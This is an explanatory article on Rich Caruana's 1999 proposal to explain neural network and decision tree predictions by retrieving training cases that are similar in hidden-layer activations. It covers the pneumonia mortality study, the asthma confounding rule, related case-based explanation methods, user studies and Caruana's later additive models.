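# Rich Caruana's 1999 "Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods"

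## Before 1999: accurate medical neural networks that could not be explained

"Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods" is a four-page paper by Rich Caruana, Hooshang Kangarloo, John David Dionisio, Usha Sinha and David Johnson. It appeared in 1999 in the proceedings of the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium. Caruana and his colleagues proposed to explain a prediction from a neural network or a decision tree by showing the user the past cases that the trained model treats as most similar to the new case.

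A few years earlier, as a graduate student, Caruana had trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The network predicted well, but the project's researchers decided against using it on patients because nobody could tell what else it had learned.

### The models in one small example

Suppose a hospital keeps a record of each past pneumonia patient: age, breathing rate, and whether the patient lived. Each record is a training case, one example from which a model learns. A new patient then arrives, and nobody knows yet how things will turn out. This patient is the query case. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

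A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 70 and, if so, whether their breathing rate is above 30. Each path of answers ends at a leaf, and the prediction is the share of past patients at that leaf who died. Anyone can follow the path if the tree is small.

The nearest-neighbours method uses distances between cases instead of questions. A program computes the distance from the query case to every training case, for instance by squaring the differences in age and breathing rate, adding the squares and taking the square root. It then counts the deaths among the closest cases, called the nearest neighbours. If 3 of the 20 closest patients died, the predicted risk is 15%.

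A neural network takes more arithmetic. The program first scales each measurement to lie between 0 and 1, so the query patient might have 0.7 for age and 0.8 for breathing rate. Each "hidden unit" multiplies these inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With weights of 2 and 3 and a constant of −3, the first hidden unit has a sum of 0.8 and outputs 0.69. A second unit, with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of −1, outputs 0.55. These two outputs are the patient's hidden-layer activations. The output unit performs the same operation on them. With weights of 3 and 1 and a constant of −4, its sum is −1.38 and its prediction is 0.20, a 20% chance of death. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights until the predictions are close to the known outcomes of the training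 cases.

So everything the network computes is visible, but 0.69 doesn't correspond to anything a doctor has a word for, and a real network has hundreds of weights or more.

### The pneumonia study

Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, which cost over $3 billion. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, where Caruana was studying, wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. This would save money and make patients with mild pneumonia more comfortable.

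Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), including Caruana, reported the project's main comparison of models in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They used records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals in 23 states, dating from July 1987 to December 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 findings that might be relevant to survival, including age, history of asthma, blood acidity and chest X-ray results. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the first 60 days, as about 11% did. The researchers built the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

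They tried eight methods. Logistic regression, the standard tool of medical statistics, adds up weighted findings into a risk score. The hierarchical mixture of experts is a kind of decision tree with soft splits, so a patient can belong 73% to one branch and 27% to another. The others were a program that learned if-then rules, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods that drew on networks of statistical dependence between findings, nearest neighbours, and a neural network. The neural network had 63 inputs (some findings went in twice, in different codings), eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

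Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because, if 11% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 89% accurate but useless. For a doctor considering sending a patient home, the error that matters is predicting survival for someone who then dies. Cooper and colleagues therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model predicted to be at lowest risk, taking first about 10% of the test set, then 20%, and so on up to 60%.

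All eight models did well by this measure. For most models, no more than two patients died among the 10% rated safest, about 435 people. Among the 30% rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died for every model. The neural network, the mixture of experts or logistic regression had the lowest error at each level, but no model was more than one percentage point worse than any other across the whole range. These differences are weak evidence for ranking the models. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to reliably separate logistic regression from the other models, depending on the model and the level.

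One difference did hold up when the researchers redrew the training and test sets at random many times. The neural network beat nearest neighbours at every level. Among the 30% of patients each method ranked safest, 0.9% died under the neural network's ranking and 1.5% under nearest neighbours'. Among the safest 60%, the figures were 2.9% and 3.4%. The researchers admitted that their version of nearest neighbours was basic. It weighted every input equally when measuring distance, and each prediction was a tally over 400 neighbours, far more patients than a doctor could look through.

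Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that the network was a black box, hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge that the data lacked. They also acknowledged a weakness in the design of the whole study. Every patient in the database had been in hospital, but the models were meant to help decide which patients could stay at home. They therefore had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

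### The asthma rule

That assumption looks badly wrong for asthma. The project discovered this through its rule learner, which was much easier to read than the network. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two example rules: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. A full set could contain hundreds of rules, but a doctor could read them one at a time and object to any that seemed wrong.

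One night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana recalled that a friend at another university, who was working on the same data, had found the rule and asked him what he thought it meant. They took it to the next project meeting, which doctors attended.

The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients. They also thought the pattern was probably real, and Caruana (2017) gave the reasons in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Hospital staff then treat them as high-risk patients, probably admit them at once, and may send them straight to intensive care. All this lowered their risk so much that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. On the podcast,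 Caruana said their chance of dying was "almost half" that of patients without asthma.

The rule was correct as a forecast, so an insurer could use it to estimate next year's costs. Using it to decide whom to admit to hospital would be dangerous, because asthmatic patients sent home would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

The neural network had learned from the same kind of data, so Caruana assumed it had picked up the pattern too. This didn't worry him much. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several repairs the team could have made, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping asthma from the inputs. He worried more about other patterns that the network had learned but the rule learner had missed, because the team would have no warning of them. The paper gives pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant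 women with pneumonia also get aggressive care, a network might rate them as low risk and so favour sending them home.

The team decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could see and change to zero or a positive number.

The decision meant giving up a lot of accuracy or very little, depending on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who lived. On one pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients of the 1997 study the network led by only about 0.02. In later accounts, Caruana calls the neural network the most accurate model of all, a stronger claim than any in the 1997 comparison. Part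 of the difference may be that the later accounts describe "multitask" networks, which learn to predict several related outcomes at once, while the 1997 network predicted only survival.

The story of the asthma rule also depends to a fair extent on memory, since neither the 1995 paper on the rule learner nor the 1997 comparison mentions it. The doctors' explanation of the rule was an informed guess that the database could not test. The pattern itself is better supported. For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 1997 data with an intelligible model, one whose whole workings a person can read and check. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did a history of chest pain, an effect nobody had known about in the 1990s.

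### Rules and trees, or similar patients

Researchers who wanted to keep an accurate network and explain its predictions to users could try to translate it into a form people could understand. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin did this in the mid-1990s with a program named TREPAN. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes how TREPAN feeds a trained network many real and made-up cases, records its predictions, and grows a decision tree that imitates them. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree matched the network's prediction on 94.1% of test cases. The tree was correct 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for an ordinary tree grown directly from the data.

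This is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after training for a model that was not built to be understood. The result was good, but it had two limits that matter for a case like asthma. First, a tree can give the same answers as the network but reach them differently, so agreement is not enough to show faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Second, Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions to keep them readable. A pattern that affects only a small group of patients could easily be left out of those questions, or fall within the 5.9% of cases where the tree and network disagreed.

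The other approach was to show the doctor similar patients instead of general rules. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving and reusing similar past cases. Part of its appeal was that people already seem to work this way. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, cites studies of physicians, car mechanics and others who draw on remembered examples. A case-based explanation supports a computer's prediction with similar past cases. A doctor can check what happened to the earlier patients and decide whether the comparison is fair.

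Richard Stamper and Bryan Todd tried case-based explanation in the early 1990s for women with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, using patient data from the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. In *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs, with an Example from Gynaecology*, they called showing similar, already diagnosed cases one of the most accountable ways for a machine to assist in diagnosis. They conceded that diagnosing by nearest neighbours is often significantly less accurate than other statistical methods, and researchers on the pneumonia project later found much the same.

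Stamper and Todd's remedy was to define a new distance between patients using calculations from a simple Bayesian classifier. The classifier works out how strongly each symptom points to each diagnosis, treating the symptoms as independent of one another once the diagnosis is given. Finding nearest neighbours by the new distance raised accuracy to the level of the Bayesian method. The new distance also matched the doctors' idea of similarity as well as the usual one did, which counts the findings on which two patients differ.

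This came close to what the pneumonia project would have needed, but the diagnosis still came from comparing cases, and the distance came from a classifier that handles each symptom separately. A neural network has no such list of symptom weights, because its hidden units mix all the inputs together. A doctor could run an ordinary nearest-neighbours search alongside the network, but the search would use a measure of similarity that had played no part in the network's prediction. Two patients might match on most of the 46 findings and differ on the one or two that had changed the network's estimate. There was still no established way to find past patients who were similar in the ways that affected an already trained network's prediction.

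## The 1999 paper: using the trained model to find similar patients

Caruana and his four co-authors used the trained model itself to measure similarity. Two patients are similar if the model processes them in nearly the same way, even if their records look very different. The model still makes the prediction, and the similar patients are used only to explain it, so a hospital loses none of the network's accuracy. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) attributes this advantage to post-hoc explanations in general.

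### From activations to similar patients

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how this worked for a network that predicted death from pneumonia. The procedure begins once training is over. A program runs every training case through the finished network and stores its hidden-layer activations. For a training case x, call this list of numbers h(x). When a new patient arrives, the program runs the query case q through the same network, which produces both a prediction and a list h(q). It then computes the distance from the query case to each training case:

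d(q, x) = ||h(q) − h(x)||

The double bars stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The arithmetic is the same as in an ordinary nearest-neighbours search, but with activations in place of age and breathing rate. Finally, the program sorts the training cases by distance and shows the doctor the closest few, along with what happened to those patients.

The doctor sees a handful of patient records in ordinary medical terms. The method uses the activations only to find these records, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret a value like 0.69. The search also takes little computation. With the eight hidden units and 9,847 training cases of the 1997 pneumonia study, the stored table would hold about 79,000 numbers.

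A decision tree can find similar patients without a distance formula. In their account of the 1999 proposal, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues write that the leaves of a tree naturally contain similar cases (*Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*). Patients at the same leaf have the same answer to every question leading to it. But a leaf may hold hundreds of patients, and the tree doesn't rank them, so a program would need another rule for choosing which ones to show.

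Later authors disagree about this part of the paper. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes the proposal as feeding a network's activations into a nearest-neighbour method and a decision tree. Olsson and colleagues' reading fits the 1999 abstract better, since the abstract names neural networks and decision trees as two kinds of model to explain.

### Why not compare the patients' records directly?

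An ordinary search counts differences that don't affect the prediction. In an invented example, each patient has two measurements, both scaled to between 0 and 1. Only the first is relevant to survival, and training has left the network's weights on the second close to zero.

| | Relevant, irrelevant measurement | Distance from query, by measurements | Hidden-layer activations | Distance from query, by activations |
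|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.80, 0.20 | – | 0.90, 0.20 | – |
| Patient A | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86, 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Patient B | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.57 |

Patient B is much closer to the query than patient A in the raw measurements. Nearly all of A's distance comes from the irrelevant measurement, which is 0.90 for A and 0.20 for the query. That difference barely changes the network's activations, so A's almost match the query's. B differs on the measurement that matters, so its activations are far from the query's, and A becomes the closer match.

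The problem gets worse with more measurements. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no differences add 10 to the squared distance, while a single difference that decides the prediction adds only 1.

One remedy would be to give each measurement a fixed weight according to its importance, but comparing activations also allows that importance to vary from patient to patient. Keane and Kenny therefore class the 1999 method as a *local* weighting, whereas a global weighting applies the same weights to every patient. The variation comes partly from the S-shaped curve in each hidden unit, which means that the same difference in breathing rate can separate some pairs of patients much more than others. If a unit's sum is 0, its output is 0.50, and a faster breathing rate that adds 0.5 to the sum raises the output to 0.62. If the sum is already 4, the same addition raises the output only from 0.98 to 0.99.

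Showing past patients with the same predicted risk would discard too much information, though it would be simpler than comparing hidden-layer activations. In the small invented network from earlier, the query patient (0.7 for age, 0.8 for breathing rate) had activations of 0.69 and 0.55 and a 20% risk of death. An older patient with slower breathing (1.0 and 0.43) has activations of 0.57 and 0.89 and the same 20% risk. Their activations are 0.36 apart because the older patient's predicted risk comes largely from age, while the query patient's comes more from breathing rate. A doctor would probably not consider them similar either.

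### Why the authors thought it suited medicine

Caruana and his co-authors gave two reasons for case-based explanation. Understanding complex models' predictions is important in medicine, and doctors are already good at interpreting cases because their training and daily practice consist largely of them. Lipton similarly notes that doctors often refer to case studies to support a planned treatment.

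The second reason is more particular to medicine, since people want to understand predictions in many other fields. It also requires a lot of the user. Keane and Kenny list several conditions for explaining a network through neighbouring cases. The network has to be reasonably accurate, the measure of similarity has to reflect what the network computes, the relation between the query and its neighbours can't be too complicated, and the user needs enough expertise to see that relation. An experienced doctor comparing pneumonia patients could plausibly meet the last condition, but a patient reading the same records might not. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts in unfamiliar subjects have difficulty with neighbours chosen from a network's internal features, most visibly when the network is wrong.

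The method also raises a privacy problem in medicine, because it needs the training records every time it explains a prediction, whereas the network needs them only during training. Su and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind are impossible if the training data must stay private. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, so a doctor at one of them would often have seen records of another hospital's patients. Removing names would help, but a detailed record of an unusual illness can still identify someone.

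### The missing tests

Keane and Kenny found no detailed results in the 1999 paper on how well the method worked, and no trials with users, although the paper does discuss how a doctor might use the cases. Olsson and colleagues say the paper "sketches ideas". So the argument for the method rests on its logic and a reasonable guess about doctors.

The researchers could have compared the neighbours found through activations with those from an ordinary search, and checked which group matched the network's predictions more closely. They could also have given doctors a mixture of good and bad predictions, with and without similar patients, and counted how many of the bad ones the doctors caught. The second test matters more, because doctors may like an explanation, and trust the network more because of it, without getting any better at noticing its mistakes. Lipton argues that anyone proposing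 a post-hoc explanation should fix a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. The 1999 paper had an objective, helping doctors understand predictions, but didn't show evidence of meeting it.

### A weakness in the distance

Plain Euclidean distance is flawed even as a measure of what the network computes, because it treats all hidden units alike when some affect the output far more than others. In the small invented network, the output unit multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 1. The query has activations of 0.69 and 0.55. Of two more past patients, C has activations of 0.79 and 0.55, and D has 0.69 and 0.70. C is closer to the query, at a distance of 0.10 against 0.15 for D. Yet the network gives C a 25% risk and D a 23% risk, so D's prediction is closer to the query's 20%.

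Multiplying each activation by its output weight before measuring the distance corrects this. C is then 0.30 away and D is still 0.15 away. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a later method that also weights activations by their connections to the predicted class, and notes that most methods for finding explanatory cases still use the raw activations. The correction is simple for a network with one hidden layer because the output weights can be read directly.

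Olsson and colleagues make a more general criticism, that the activation distance is not "theoretically well-defined". Training pushes the network towards correct outputs, but it doesn't require a gap of 0.1 between two patients to mean the same thing in every hidden unit, or in every part of a unit's range. Olsson and colleagues instead define two cases as similar if leaving out either one would produce the same probability model, and derive distances from that definition. Their approach needs a model that outputs probabilities, and they have to approximate because the outcome of a new case is unknown, but their definition makes clear what a small distance is supposed to mean.

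### Similar cases and the cases behind a prediction

A doctor shown five similar patients might naturally assume that the network made its prediction *because* of those five. For a decision tree that is nearly true, because a list of everyone at the leaf contains every outcome that went into the predicted risk. Su and colleagues judge the faithfulness of such explanations by whether they include all the training cases that the model consulted. Showing five patients from a leaf of 200 is easier on the doctor but less faithful. (Patients at other leaves also had some influence, since they helped determine which questions the tree contains.)

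A neural network makes predictions using its weights and doesn't look up past patients, so it would give the same answer if someone deleted all the training records. Every training case helped set those weights, but we can't tell from a case's distance to the new patient alone how much it contributed. A very similar patient may have made almost no difference, for instance because the training set contained hundreds of others like them.

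Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, separate similarity from contribution mathematically. They fit a linear model to a trained network's activations and rewrite its score for the query as a sum over the training cases. Each training case x adds its outcome multiplied by a coefficient:

α(x) = h(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ h(q)

Each entry in the table G is a sum of products of activations over the whole training set, so the coefficient for one patient depends on all the others. The distance d(q, x) depends only on that patient and the query.

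The patients in the table above show the difference. If A and B were the entire training set, A's coefficient would be 1.13 and B's would be −0.14. Adding an exact copy of A would leave A's distance to the query at 0.06 but reduce its coefficient to 0.56, because A and its copy would split the original coefficient equally. B's negative coefficient is also odd, because if deaths count as 1 and survivals as 0, B's death would slightly lower the score for the query. Yan and colleagues accept that a negative coefficient can't serve as a measure of relevance.

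Their sums also describe the fitted linear model, which may differ from the network it imitates. An influence function measures contribution more directly, by estimating how a prediction would change if one training case had more or less weight in training. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, includes an example in which two training images harmed the prediction for a test image even though all three had the same label. The 1999 method was proposed for finding the cases that the model treats as most similar, and a similar case can be useful to a doctor whether or not it shaped the weights. But the doctor shouldn't read the list as a history of how the network learned its answer.

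### Would it have caught the asthma problem?

A network can also group patients together for bad medical reasons. Suppose the pneumonia network rated an asthmatic patient as low risk, and the search returned ten similar past patients, most of whom had asthma and all of whom had survived. The records would be genuine, but if aggressive treatment had kept those patients alive, their survival would be weak evidence that the new patient would be safe at home without it. A hurried doctor could still easily conclude from the records that the patient could be sent home.

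A more suspicious doctor, who considers asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, might instead find it strange to see ten asthmatic patients in a row offered in support of a low-risk prediction. If the records also showed how many had gone to intensive care, the doctor could easily work out why the model predicted low risk. The prediction alone doesn't include this information, so the method could plausibly have exposed the problem.

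It would have done so only for a doctor who happened to be looking at an asthmatic patient. Caruana had worried more about the patterns nobody knew about, such as the hypothetical one for pregnant women. Case-based explanation deals with one query at a time, and the project team would not have known which queries to try. Even if they had run the method on thousands of patients, someone would still have had to spot what was wrong with the neighbours. The rule learner, by contrast, had produced a single rule about asthma that the doctors could reject.

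### The 2000 chapter

Caruana (2000) returned to the subject in *Case-Based Explanation for Artificial Neural Nets*, this time as sole author. The six-page chapter appeared in the proceedings of a conference in Göteborg, Sweden, on neural networks in medicine and biology.

Green, Ekelund and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining artificial neural network ensembles*, describe the chapter as explaining a network's reasoning through a set of similar cases. They preferred a different kind of explanation for their own networks, which they used to detect acute heart problems from the electrocardiograms of patients with chest pain. They argued that doctors in a stressful emergency department need a quick explanation, often just a list of the measurements that mattered most for the patient.

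This is a fair objection, since reading five patient records takes longer than reading five measurements. But their own results suggest that the shorter list has problems too. They gave two physicians the electrocardiograms of 344 patients and had each physician pick the five most important of 110 features for every patient. The physicians' choices had little in common at first. Allowing for strongly correlated features raised the typical overlap to two or three out of five.

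## 2000 to 2015: parallel systems, first user tests and Caruana's change of approach

Also in 1999, Shin and Park at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published a similar method, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a nearest-neighbours search of its training cases supplies the explanation. Their search compared cases by the original measurements, each given a weight calculated from the network, whereas Caruana's method compared patients by their hidden-layer activations.

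### Weights from the network

Keane and Kenny describe four ways in which the Korean group calculated these weights. One of them, called sensitivity, sets a feature (an input such as age) to zero and records how much the network's output changes. A program does this for every training case and takes the average:

w_j = (1/n) Σ |f(x) − f(x with feature j set to 0)|

Here f(x) is the network's output for training case x, and the sum runs over all n training cases. The vertical bars mean that a fall in the output counts as much as a rise. Features with larger weights count for more in the distance between two cases.

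Suppose the small invented network from earlier was trained on just two patients, each with a predicted risk of 20%. The first had 0.7 for age and 0.8 for breathing rate. Setting age to zero lowers this patient's risk to 5%, a change of 0.15, and setting breathing rate to zero lowers it to 7%, a change of 0.13. For the second patient, who was older and breathed more slowly, the changes are 0.17 and 0.10. Averaging the changes across both patients gives age a weight of 0.16 and breathing rate a weight of 0.12.

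A doctor can read these weights, which is an advantage over activations. Keane and Kenny suspect that few researchers pursued Caruana's approach because it seemed less transparent. But the weights are averages, so a single pair can't show that age matters far more than breathing rate for the older patient and only slightly more for the younger one. Setting a feature to zero can also create an impossible patient, such as an 18-year-old with the illnesses of a 90-year-old.

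The Korean group tested its four kinds of weight on semiconductor manufacturing data and then on standard datasets, including one on breast cancer. Sensitivity and another measure, activity, seemed to do best, although the results varied between datasets. In 2004 the group reported that weights tailored to each query did markedly better than fixed ones. However, the network in that system learned to produce the weights and made no predictions of its own, so the method couldn't explain an existing network.

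Keane and Kenny consider the Korean work "arguably" more complete than Caruana's, which seems fair, since the Korean group compared several methods on real data and the 1999 paper gave no detailed results. Yet Keane and Kenny found that reviews of deep learning regularly credited Caruana's paper and left out the Korean ones. The Korean comparisons measured how well the weights captured what the network had learned. It was still unclear whether the retrieved cases helped anyone understand a prediction.

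The question remained open for most later systems too. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 papers from searches in early 2019 and read 90 of them in full. Only 34, describing 21 systems, paired a network that made predictions with a separate case search that explained them. Many of the others used a network to improve the predictions of a case-based system. In all the papers they examined, they found fewer than five with an adequate user test of whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

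### New weights for every query

Fixed weights work badly when a feature matters for some people and not for others. Body weight, for example, affects blood alcohol only in someone who has been drinking. Nugent and Cunningham dealt with this in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005) by calculating new weights for each query case.

Their program makes many altered copies of the query, changing one feature at a time. It might add a little random noise to the drinking time, or replace "lunch" with "snack". It runs the copies through the network and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, which gives each feature one coefficient. Copies closer to the query count for more in the fit, because blood alcohol rises after drinking and then falls, so a line fitted to distant points could have the wrong slope. The program then uses the sizes of the coefficients as weights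 in a search for real training cases.

In one example, the network predicted a blood alcohol reading of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The program retrieved the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a reading of 21. A short text attributed his lower reading to the longer time and the smaller amount. For another man, who had drunk nothing, the program correctly found that the amount of alcohol was the only feature that mattered.

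Nugent and Cunningham argued that cases avoid a problem with rules and trees, which get longer and harder to read when they describe a complex model faithfully. A past case is equally easy to read however complex the model is. But their choice of case still depends on a linear approximation, which can be wrong. In the first example, the text ignored a 9 kg difference in body weight. In another, where both men had drunk only 4.9 units, it treated a 5 kg difference as significant. The same amount of alcohol is more concentrated in a smaller body, so body weight should matter at least as much for the men who drank more. A user could not easily tell whether the network or the approximation was at fault.

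LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a popular method from 2016, also alters the query and fits a local linear model. LIME presents the coefficients as the explanation, while Nugent and Cunningham also used them to find a past case. Keane and Kenny point out that the LIME paper doesn't cite the Irish work. They also report that LIME's weights were not appreciably better for retrieving cases than popular fixed weights such as sensitivity. This is surprising given the drinking example and the Korean result from 2004, so it is uncertain how much recalculating the weights for every query helps in practice.

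### Do people find past cases convincing?

Cunningham had already tested case-based explanation on people in 2003, with Doyle and Loughrey. They showed 37 people predictions of whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Some predictions came with a similar past case, some with a rule and some with no explanation, and the participants judged how convincing each one was. They found predictions with cases significantly more convincing than predictions with rules. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake call it the first study they know of that tested past cases as explanations on human subjects.

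The result is encouraging for Caruana's idea but doesn't test it directly. The predictions came from a case-based system, so the past case was the basis for the prediction, which isn't true of a neural network. Most people have some idea of how food, body weight and time affect drunkenness, so they could easily judge whether two drinkers were comparable. The study also measured how convincing people found the predictions, not whether they noticed when a prediction was wrong.

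The most similar case may not be the most convincing one either. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, imagine a friend telling you that you're too drunk to drive. She could mention someone just like you who was over the limit. If she can't find an exact match, she should mention someone of your weight who had eaten as much as you and drunk *less* but was still over the limit, because then you almost certainly are too. Such a case lies between the query and the decision boundary, which separates cases with different predictions.

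Cummins and Bridge cite an earlier experiment in which an expert chose a case nearer the boundary over the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. The ninth time, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. That system needed an expert to specify how useful each difference between two cases would be in an explanation. Cummins and Bridge found a method that takes less work. The simplest version of their program finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, then picks the case most similar to it that has the same outcome as the query. They asked 30 staff and students to choose between explanations, and 27 preferred this program's case to the one selected using the expert's measures.

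*Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, describes a later study by Doyle and colleagues that covered blood alcohol, an "e-clinic" and hospital admission for bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children. For bronchiolitis, participants preferred cases nearer the boundary, but they didn't in the other two areas. Doyle and colleagues suggested that this was because bronchiolitis is more complex, which made it harder for users to see which way each difference pushed the outcome.

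This kind of persuasion could be dangerous with the pneumonia data. Suppose a system predicts low risk for a patient without asthma and shows the doctor an otherwise similar patient with asthma who survived. The doctor might reason that if even an asthmatic patient survived, this one should be fine at home. But the asthmatic patient may have survived because of intensive care. Cummins and Bridge used only correct predictions in their comparison, so they didn't test whether people would reject a wrong prediction when shown a persuasive case for it.

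Showing a similar case with the opposite outcome might make users more cautious. Gates and colleagues tested this with 89 participants and found that it lowered ratings of how convincing the explanation was and how much participants would trust the system. They treated this as a drawback, but about half of the predictions in their study were wrong, so some loss of trust was probably justified.

### Caruana's additive models

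On the Microsoft Research podcast in 2018, Caruana said it had "always kind of bothered" him that he had trained the most accurate pneumonia model, a neural network, and then argued against using it. After joining Microsoft around 2010, he changed his approach and began working with an intern from Cornell on models that would be as accurate as the network but readable. They started from generalized additive models, which statisticians had invented in the 1980s.

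Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so every extra year changes the risk score by the same amount. A generalized additive model gives age a curve, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can read as a line graph. Each f_ij covers two features together, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can read it as a heat map. The model only adds these terms up. For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which gives −1.85, or a 14% risk if the other terms add up to zero.

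A program builds the curves from many small decision trees. After fitting the best model with single features, it ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, so the model consists of 56 graphs, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs.

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues compared the models on the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1997 study and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost, the two opaque models in the comparison, each combine many decision trees. The table gives the AUC for each model.

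| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On both tasks, a readable additive model did about as well as the best opaque model or slightly better. Much of its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came from using curves for age and other measurements. Medical experts had divided these measurements into ranges for logistic regression, and when the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

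On the podcast, Caruana said the new models were just as accurate as his old neural network. The 2015 paper supports this only indirectly, because its comparison doesn't include a neural network. The old network's small lead over logistic regression on these patients would put it roughly level with the additive model. But its lead was much larger on the other pneumonia dataset, which would have been the harder test, and the 2015 paper doesn't test the additive model there.

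The asthma pattern was easy to find because asthma had its own graph, which showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. Chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again responsible.

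The heart rate graph exposed a problem in the data. It showed no difference between rates of 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded value in that range, apparently because the database listed normal heart rates as zero. Although a graph shows exactly how the model uses a feature, people still have to work out why. The age graph, for example, had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, but Caruana and colleagues warned that such details could also be accidents of the data.

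### What Caruana said about the change

Caruana's main public argument has been that high accuracy on test data doesn't make a medical model safe. In a keynote, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients. He said it wouldn't be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. On the podcast, he added that test patients have received the same kind of care as training patients, so learning that asthma is protective raises a model's test accuracy. Correcting that mistake would make the model safer but lower its test score.

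Caruana continued to work on explaining opaque models, but without using similar cases. In his 2018 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he proposed training an intelligible model to imitate a deep network and then reading the imitation. Craven and Shavlik had done something similar with decision trees in the 1990s. Caruana said on the podcast that the technique wasn't yet perfect. *Explainable Medical AI* (Arsentyev, 2025) summarizes a two-hour interview with him about the shift from opaque networks to "explainable boosting machines", a later name for his additive models, and about combining these with large language models.

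Caruana doesn't seem to have said publicly what he now thinks of the 1999 method, so any account of why he moved away from it is inference. The 2015 paper describes what happened with the pneumonia network but doesn't cite the 1999 paper. He told the story again on the 2018 podcast without mentioning case-based explanation.

### Five patients or 56 graphs

One plausible reason is that a few similar patients provide very little information about risk. About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so five chosen at random would all have survived 56% of the time. If asthma halved the risk, five patients with asthma would all have survived 75% of the time. Seeing five survivors therefore hardly helps a doctor tell whether asthma lowers the risk. The asthma graph uses every patient with asthma in the training set, so it can reveal such a difference.

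A team also wouldn't know which query cases to try. If a dangerous pattern affects one patient in a hundred, a team that checks 50 patients at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Even when an affected patient comes up, the neighbours will probably resemble that patient in several ways. If they all have asthma, are young and have normal blood pressure, the team can't tell from their records which of these lowered the prediction.

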